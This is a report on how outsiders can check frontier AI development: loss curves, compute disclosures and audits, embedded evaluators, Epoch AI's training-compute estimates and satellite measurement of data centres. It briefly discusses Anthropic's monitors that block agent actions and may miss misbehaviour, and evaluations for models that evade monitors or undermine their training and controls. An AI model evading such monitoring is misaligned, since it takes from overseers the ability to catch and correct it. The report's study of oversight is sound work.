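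Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own curve, which runs from Claude 1 to its most capable internal system. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was "responding in kind".

Readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company uses its own test data and its own units. Different units alone can have a large effect. Suppose one company's software splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while the other's splits the same passage into 1,040 longer tokens and its model has an average loss of 1.00. Both models have a total loss of 1,040, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second model's reported loss is 25 per cent higher.

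Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. Differences in test data are harder to correct for, since some kinds of text are more predictable than others. For a fair comparison, both companies would have to use the same passages, and somebody would have to keep these secret so that neither trained on them.

### Loss as a limit

OpenAI published the data partly to support a proposal, which Kaplan summarises as a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would commit not to cross each limit until it reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its models.

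Kaplan welcomes the sharing of loss data but argues that loss is a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan uses for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

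| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities, not an upper one. He also warns that a cap could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more training afterwards, which might be less safe.

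The objection is convincing for the models in the table. Mowshowitz reads the OpenAI curve as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. On that reading, monitoring only loss would have missed almost three years of progress. It would have detected the 2026 acceleration. Loss therefore seems more useful as an early warning than as a limit.

Kaplan would use a capability score measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results for models that outsiders cannot use. He also says in passing that outsiders have overestimated how much compute Claude models needed.

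Unlike warnings about jailbreaks, limits raise an antitrust question, because the law is generally strict about competitors agreeing to restrict their output, even for good reasons. Kaplan describes OpenAI's limits as ones that companies could adopt individually, which might reduce the legal risk.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic had already published three other measurements on 17 September 2026 to give outsiders a better view of development inside AI companies. Until then, the evidence on how far AI was automating AI research depended almost entirely on what *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

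The first measurement is the share of research and development that AI performs. Its scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work, to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the collaborative level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

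To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 378 detailed types within a larger hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Using Claude as the judge is a weakness, because it could misjudge its own contribution and shift the total without anyone noticing. The jump since February is too big to be a scoring error, unless Anthropic also changed its method.

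Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

The second measurement covers oversight. A monitoring system checks what AI agents are about to do and can stop them. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read the 50 or so with the highest priority. These numbers are hard to interpret because a low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of their bad behaviour.

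The third measurement is how compute was divided between AI development and safety research in the week of 13 to 20 July. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not represent the company's whole effort on safety. A single week could also be unusual.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But a government cannot work out how many operations a company performed from percentages alone. It would also need the total, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes compute among the commercially sensitive information that the company cannot fully publish.

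### A proposal for regular compute disclosures

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies report such figures regularly and in a form others can check. A company would log every job run on its chips, including the hours used, the type of chip and the user. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by purpose. It might publish the results every two weeks, and an outside auditor would then verify them.

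One of their examples looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results then used for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first and third rows add up to 66 per cent for improving capabilities. In a second example, where a company has agreed to slow down, that share falls to 20 per cent and the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

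Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could verify a slowdown. They describe seven ways to attack it and worry most about two. A company could do capabilities research on outside computers that its log does not cover, or it could label that research as something else. Either can happen without an outright lie, as staff under pressure gradually reinterpret the categories. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen believe stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, a company that declared 20 per cent for capabilities could be using 26 per cent.

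Relabelling is hard to prevent because many projects improve both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen count any project with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) similarly argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that wrongly counting a harmless project is better than missing one that speeds up AI progress.

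As a further check, companies would publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10 per cent of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities research, the chance of picking at least one such project would be about

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent.

If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. Repeating the exercise every two weeks would raise the chance, provided readers could recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

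The sampling does not detect computers missing from the log. To find those, an auditor would need evidence from outside the company, such as records of chip purchases and cloud contracts.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have begun to admit outsiders who could do some of this checking. In October 2026 Anthropic admitted six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and gave them laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams have. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also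 working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Narrow categories of redaction can still cover much of the evidence. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and AP (2026) reported its finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

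OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

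Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements in detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

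Like the EU's incident rules, the ban on publishing leaves foreign governments without early warning from unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or controls. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

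Evaluators' independence is another concern. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions, because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and because it cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused. This should make pressure easier to spot, but OpenAI still decides whether to invite Transluce back.

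### Developers outside these arrangements

All the developers in these arrangements are American. The Forum has no Chinese member, and in its exchange about copying, members treat Chinese companies as the threat, so those companies seem unlikely to join soon. SpaceX, which signed the White House Accord, is not a member either. Mowshowitz has urged Google and other developers to publish loss curves too.

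Chinese developers also reveal a good deal by releasing the weights of many of their best models. When a release includes the model as it stood after pretraining, anyone can measure its loss on any text. A government institute would have to wait for each release, but it could then test several such models on the same secret texts and compare their losses directly, which nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can do with those companies' curves.

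## Independent estimates of training compute

Laws set their thresholds by the number of operations used to train a model. The leading developers almost never publish this number, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that also tracks data centres and chip sales, maintains a large public database of these estimates. The database covers 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them, or 38 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Records*.

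### What the database contains

A model qualifies under Epoch AI's *Inclusion* if it learns from data, someone has trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. Epoch labels about 30 per cent of the models as notable. A model can earn this label with, for example, 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, the best result on a recognised benchmark or a very expensive training run.

Staff find new models by following the news, leading developers' releases and benchmark results. They aim to add prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. Coverage is probably worse outside language and vision, and unannounced models are missing. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's loss curve of December 2026 included three models it had never released.

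Epoch illustrates its fields with Llama 2-70B, a well-documented model that Meta released in July 2023.

| Field | Entry for Llama 2-70B | Share of all models with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 64% |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ operations | 38% |
| Type of chip | Nvidia A100 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 1,000 | 23% |
| Power draw | About 0.8 megawatts | 21% |
| Training time | 1,728 hours | 15% |
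| Utilisation (share of peak speed achieved) | 42% | 2% |

Many records also have notes explaining how Epoch reached a figure, so a reader who disagrees with an assumption can redo the calculation.

Each record has a confidence grade for its least certain figure, usually the compute. Epoch is 90% confident that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate for "Confident" records, 10 for "Likely" ones and about 31 for "Speculative" ones. The true value for a Speculative estimate of 10²⁶ could therefore be anywhere from about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold, to about 3 × 10²⁷.

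### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. To process one token, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token. For these, N includes only the parameters that are active at one time.

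The second method uses the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs.

The training compute of Llama 2-70B can be estimated either from its parameters and training data or from the chip time used. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, using each token once. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on A100s, which have a peak of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16-bit precision. For the estimate from chip time, Epoch assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent.

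- From size and data: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³
- From hardware: 1,720,320 × 3,600 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³

The first estimate is about 9 per cent higher than the second. The two would match if utilisation had been 43.5 per cent, so a slightly low guess at utilisation could explain the whole difference.

Epoch prefers the first method when it has enough information, because the second usually requires a guess about utilisation. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation instead of 30 raises the estimate by two thirds. Missing details about numerical precision can matter more. For MedBERT, a model whose developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of four.

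The first method is also an approximation. For the original 2017 Transformer, which had 210 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, it gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn words into numbers, which contain about 62 million parameters but involve almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller part of today's large models.

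### When a developer discloses nothing

Neither method works without its inputs. The newsletter *The Memo* (2026) quotes the chief executive of xAI as saying that Grok-5 has 6 trillion parameters, but compute can't be calculated from that without the number of training tokens. Epoch estimated GPT-4's compute from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run, and graded the estimate Speculative.

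Epoch can also estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, such as Meta's Llama 3 family, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the undisclosed model's score. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more reliable, and Epoch may adjust the result using what it knows about the developer's chips.

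This method assumes the secretive developer needs about as much compute as the others to reach the same score. If its training methods are three times as efficient, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but it has to judge a secret model's efficiency from the outside.

Even rough estimates have recently become rare for the leading models. In 2023, 44 of the 70 notable base models in Epoch's data (63 per cent) had a disclosed or estimated compute figure. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that by December 2026, none of the leading models on a timeline built from Epoch's data had compute figures from their developers, and almost none from the previous year had even a crude estimate.

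These two counts cover different groups of models, so they do not give an exact rate of decline. Epoch's definition of a frontier model also varies. *Records* uses the top five models by training compute at release, while Epoch AI's *Overview* uses the top ten. The trend towards secrecy is still clear. Bachler (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies already track these figures and should have to publish them.

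### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He said public estimates had typically been too high. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on the social network X that many of the models had used far fewer. McCandlish later clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

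Anthropic's disclosure was a rare chance to check outside estimates against a developer's own account, but little could be compared because Anthropic gave an upper limit without naming the models, and Epoch had estimates for almost none of the past year's leading models. Epoch does not appear to have published a reply or revision in the first few days afterward.

Epoch's earlier projections allow a rough comparison. In 2025 it extrapolated growth of 4.6 times a year in the compute of the largest training run. The first model it believed to have passed 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. At that rate, the largest run by November 2026 would be at least

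10²⁶ × 4.6^1.75 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations.

Most Claude models of 2026 were therefore trained with at most one-fourteenth of the compute projected for the frontier. The projection concerns the largest run at any company, so this does not refute it, but the trend is a poor guide to the compute used to train a typical leading model.

Other public estimates were more specific. *The Memo* suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 had about 5 trillion parameters and had trained on 100 trillion tokens. If one eighth of the parameters were active at a time, the total would be about 3.8 × 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models. After Anthropic's statement he suggested a smaller model and half as many tokens per parameter:

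- Before: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶
- After: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

Nesov had based his estimate partly on what Anthropic probably earns from running the model. He could keep the new figures consistent with those earnings by assuming the chips run less efficiently. The public evidence was evidently too weak to distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of four.

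A company's total spending is also a poor guide to the compute used in a single training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $70 million, less than 1 per cent of the quarter's spending. The rest can go to experiments, synthetic data and serving customers, so estimating a run's compute from the company's total requires guessing what share went into that run.

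The LessWrong discussion was mainly about whether Anthropic's largest models were under the limit. backslashN took the statement to cover most of Anthropic's frontier models and called this bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded the limit. He thought Opus 5.5 had probably exceeded it as well.

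Nesov's reading is more careful. In a tally of models, the small Haiku 5.5 counts as much as Fable 5.2, so "most" could be true even if all the largest models exceeded 10²⁶. But Anthropic also said that some models below the limit had advanced the frontier, and any law that uses 10²⁶ to identify frontier models would miss them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June for a 10²⁵ threshold for large developers.

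### Why one total says less than it used to

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to an article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. More pretraining usually meant a better model, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to capability. Training after the pretraining stage has since weakened the link between total compute and capability.

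The article compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built by training GPT-4o further with reinforcement learning. This extra training probably used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, but scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard maths problems. Part of the gain came from letting o1 generate longer reasoning when answering. Using the extra training compute for more pretraining instead would have made almost no difference.

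A model's training compute total may also leave out some of the compute behind it. Companies distil smaller "student" models from larger "teacher" models, both their own and competitors', and the compute that trained the teacher usually does not count towards the student's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute.

Synthetic data and reward models raise the same problem. Generating training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, must also be trained. The EU's rules count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Executive Order 14110 did not, and neither does Epoch.

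A model can have several correct totals for training compute, depending on what is counted. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate synthetic data, and the model also learns from a teacher model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch's method counts pretraining and reinforcement learning, which gives 9 × 10²⁵, just below the American threshold. Adding the synthetic data gives 1.1 × 10²⁶, just above it. Also adding the teacher's training gives 3.1 × 10²⁶.

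Researchers disagree about how quickly better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a common scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year.

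For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year. Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the American threshold, and excluded reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods, so progress at the frontier could well be faster.

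Kaplan concludes from recent progress that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even with no limit on its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as for the final run.

### Forecasts of how many models would pass each threshold

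In 2025, researchers mostly expected too many models to pass the compute thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

Epoch first projected the compute of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010. It projected about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

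The 2027 date in Epoch's forecast of 30 models above 10²⁶ is only weeks away, but nobody outside the companies can count these models properly because no compute figures are available for the leading ones. Anthropic's statement suggests that the number may be lower than spending would imply. Epoch's main scenario had investment in the largest cluster growing about threefold a year. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, yet most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. Other developers may have relied more on large runs, so this does not show that the forecast was wrong.

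It is too early to judge Kumar and Manning's forecast. Developers must file notifications with the European Commission, and if the Commission publishes the number, it could eventually be used to check the forecast. Both counts would need to use the same definition of a model. For example, Epoch's forecast counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 uses V3's pretraining, but a regulator might count them separately.

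### Trends, screening and proof

Large errors in individual estimates matter less for trends. If the errors of 100 Speculative estimates are independent, they partly cancel out, and the geometric mean should be accurate to within a factor of about 1.4, compared with 31 for a single estimate. A shared bias does not cancel out, so if every estimate is three times too high, the mean is too, although the growth rate is still correct. If the bias grows each year because secret methods are improving faster than public ones, the growth rate will also be too high. Shared bias is a real concern because Anthropic has said that public estimates were "typically" too high.

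Estimates are also useful for deciding which models to examine first. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. The estimates do not have to be exact. Llama 2-70B, at about 8 × 10²³ operations, would still be below 10²⁵ if the true figure were ten times higher.

Proving that a particular run crossed a threshold is much harder. Suppose Epoch's estimate for a model is 3 × 10²⁶, three times the American threshold. If Epoch's errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the confidence grades imply the following.

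| Grade | Range for nine cases in ten | Chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁶ | 95% |
| Likely | 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁷ | 78% |
| Speculative | 1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁷ | 70% |

If Speculative estimates tend to be three times too high, the last figure falls to 50 per cent. A government could reasonably ask the developer questions on that basis, but could not accuse it of breaking a rule. Epoch grades an estimate Confident mainly when the developer has published most of the necessary details, and a developer trying to hide a training run would not publish them.

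## Finding and measuring AI data centres from satellite images and permits

A data centre is harder to hide than the details of the training runs inside it. Alongside its estimates for models, Epoch AI keeps a database of AI data centres, which covered 99 sites in late November 2026. The database gives estimates of each site's power, compute and cost, and dates for the stages of its construction. These figures describe capacity, so they limit what a developer could have trained at a site but don't show what it did train.

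### From a news report to a building

The search for a data centre usually starts with written leads, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists news reports, company announcements, social media posts and other databases as sources. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI staff looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

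Three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- **Cooling units.** AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually extends outside the building. From above, it looks like rows of boxes with fans on top, either on the roof or along the walls.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long, thin containers, lined up beside the building. They have no large fans on top.
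- **A substation.** This connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it is usually an open grey slab with metal frames and cables, but in China it is often inside a building of its own.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that a huge building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, and that a substation next door may serve somebody else. According to the guide, analysts can identify most features in images with 50-centimetre pixels, but need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on some chillers. Such images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have ten-metre pixels, which are small enough to show when land was cleared and when a roof was completed.

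The guide considers satellite images better for following construction than for finding data centres without a lead, since the buildings can look too generic.

### Permits and announcements

Images show what is on the site, and permits can show what the owner plans to add. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments publish the applications online. An application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes the site's blueprints and owner. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but it is increasingly far lower at the largest AI sites, and Epoch AI checks it against other evidence.

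Company announcements need more caution. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100-megawatt (MW) site in Ajman, due to be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete. FAS found parts of the foundations still missing in an image from 3 April, and judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but by then it had moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

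Images can also reveal permit breaches. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 there by April 2025. xAI began removing the extra turbines after complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### From cooling towers to chips

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the size of a site's cooling system indicates how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts a unit's capacity from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it occupies. Two formulas follow:

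IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power available to the computers and their network. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the efficiency ratio from the EU's energy reports, calculated at full capacity. Its default is 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

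At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document provides a check, because it puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 212 million watts, or 212 MW.

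The two figures agree to within 1 per cent, but the permit confirms only the cooling capacity. With an overhead of 1.2, the first formula would give about 175 MW for the computers, whereas Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 79 MW for each building. Lighting and power supplies cannot explain the difference. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, in which case counting the towers alone would give an estimate more than twice as high.

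The next step is from power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200 chips, multiplying the two overheads gives about 1.74.

Stargate Abilene, a site in Texas that Oracle runs for OpenAI, shows the whole calculation. Epoch AI had six sources for its power, including direct reports, the cooling equipment and the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total facility power per building, and the staff settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy. If the building uses B200s, which draw about 1.2 kilowatts each, and has a peak PUE of 1.4, then:

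- IT power is 147 ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW.
- Each chip needs 1.2 × 1.74 ≈ 2.09 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment.
- The building can hold 105,000 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 50,000 chips.
- At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per B200, that is 125,000 H100-equivalents.

At 40 per cent of peak speed, one such building could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. Estimates based on the six sources would range from 48,000 to 65,000 chips.

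### Why the type of chip matters

Often nobody outside the company knows which chips are in a building, so Epoch AI infers the type from estimates of what the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened. This assumption can affect the estimate of computing capacity more than the power estimate does. The three finished buildings in Omaha each have 79 MW of IT power, but the first, which opened in 2024, counts as 40,000 H100-equivalents and the third, which opened in 2026, as 111,000. The difference comes entirely from the newer Google chips that the third building presumably contains.

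The same is true across sites. The first three columns below come from the database, and the last is compute divided by power.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Omaha (Google) | 237 | 199,000 | 840 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
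| Horinger (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

A megawatt in Abilene provides about 2.6 times as much compute as a megawatt in Horinger. A treaty that limited data centres by their power would therefore allow some countries far more compute than others.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 MW is a range of 71 to 140 MW. Where Epoch AI had a figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, its cooling model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. However, it had tuned the model partly on these same cases, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy at new sites. Estimates based on product specifications alone could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction.

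Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. For Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the staff first used their model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The mistake was easy to notice because 1.5 gigawatts was impossible for a building of that size, but an error of 50 per cent might have gone into the database unnoticed.

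The figures can also be months old. When Epoch AI updated the Omaha entry in September 2026, its latest high-resolution image was from May. It estimated the third building's opening date, 30 June, from how little work remained in that image. Clouds can delay new images further. Satellite images are much less frequent than the near-continuous recordings of the nuclear test-ban network, though buildings also change much more slowly than seismic waves.

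### How much of the world the database covers

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI estimates this share by comparing the compute at the sites it knows about with a world total estimated from chip sales. The interval is wide because both numbers are uncertain.

Coverage has still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a first version covering 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of global compute. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of global compute. The next 13 sites added only two percentage points, presumably because many were smaller and the world total was also growing.

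Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa together have 37 of the 99 sites. The United States has the most large AI data centres, but its sites are also easier to find because American local governments publish many permits, while practice elsewhere varies. The project also started with American sites. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of the data, points out that only three of the 86 sites it covers are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources. To correct some of the imbalance, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. The EU's compulsory energy reports could fill gaps if the Commission released them site by site.

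The database also leaves out smaller data centres and, with some exceptions, those that opened before 2024. There are many data centres below 100 MW, and together they could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Anyone may download and reuse the estimates for free, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025). The open licence does not cover the high-resolution images, which belong to commercial suppliers. A government could repeat the analysis using the published formulas, but it would have to buy the images or use its own satellites.

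### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

China is the hardest important case for this method because permits like those in the US are not available. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is based mainly on satellite images of a campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, built by Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips.

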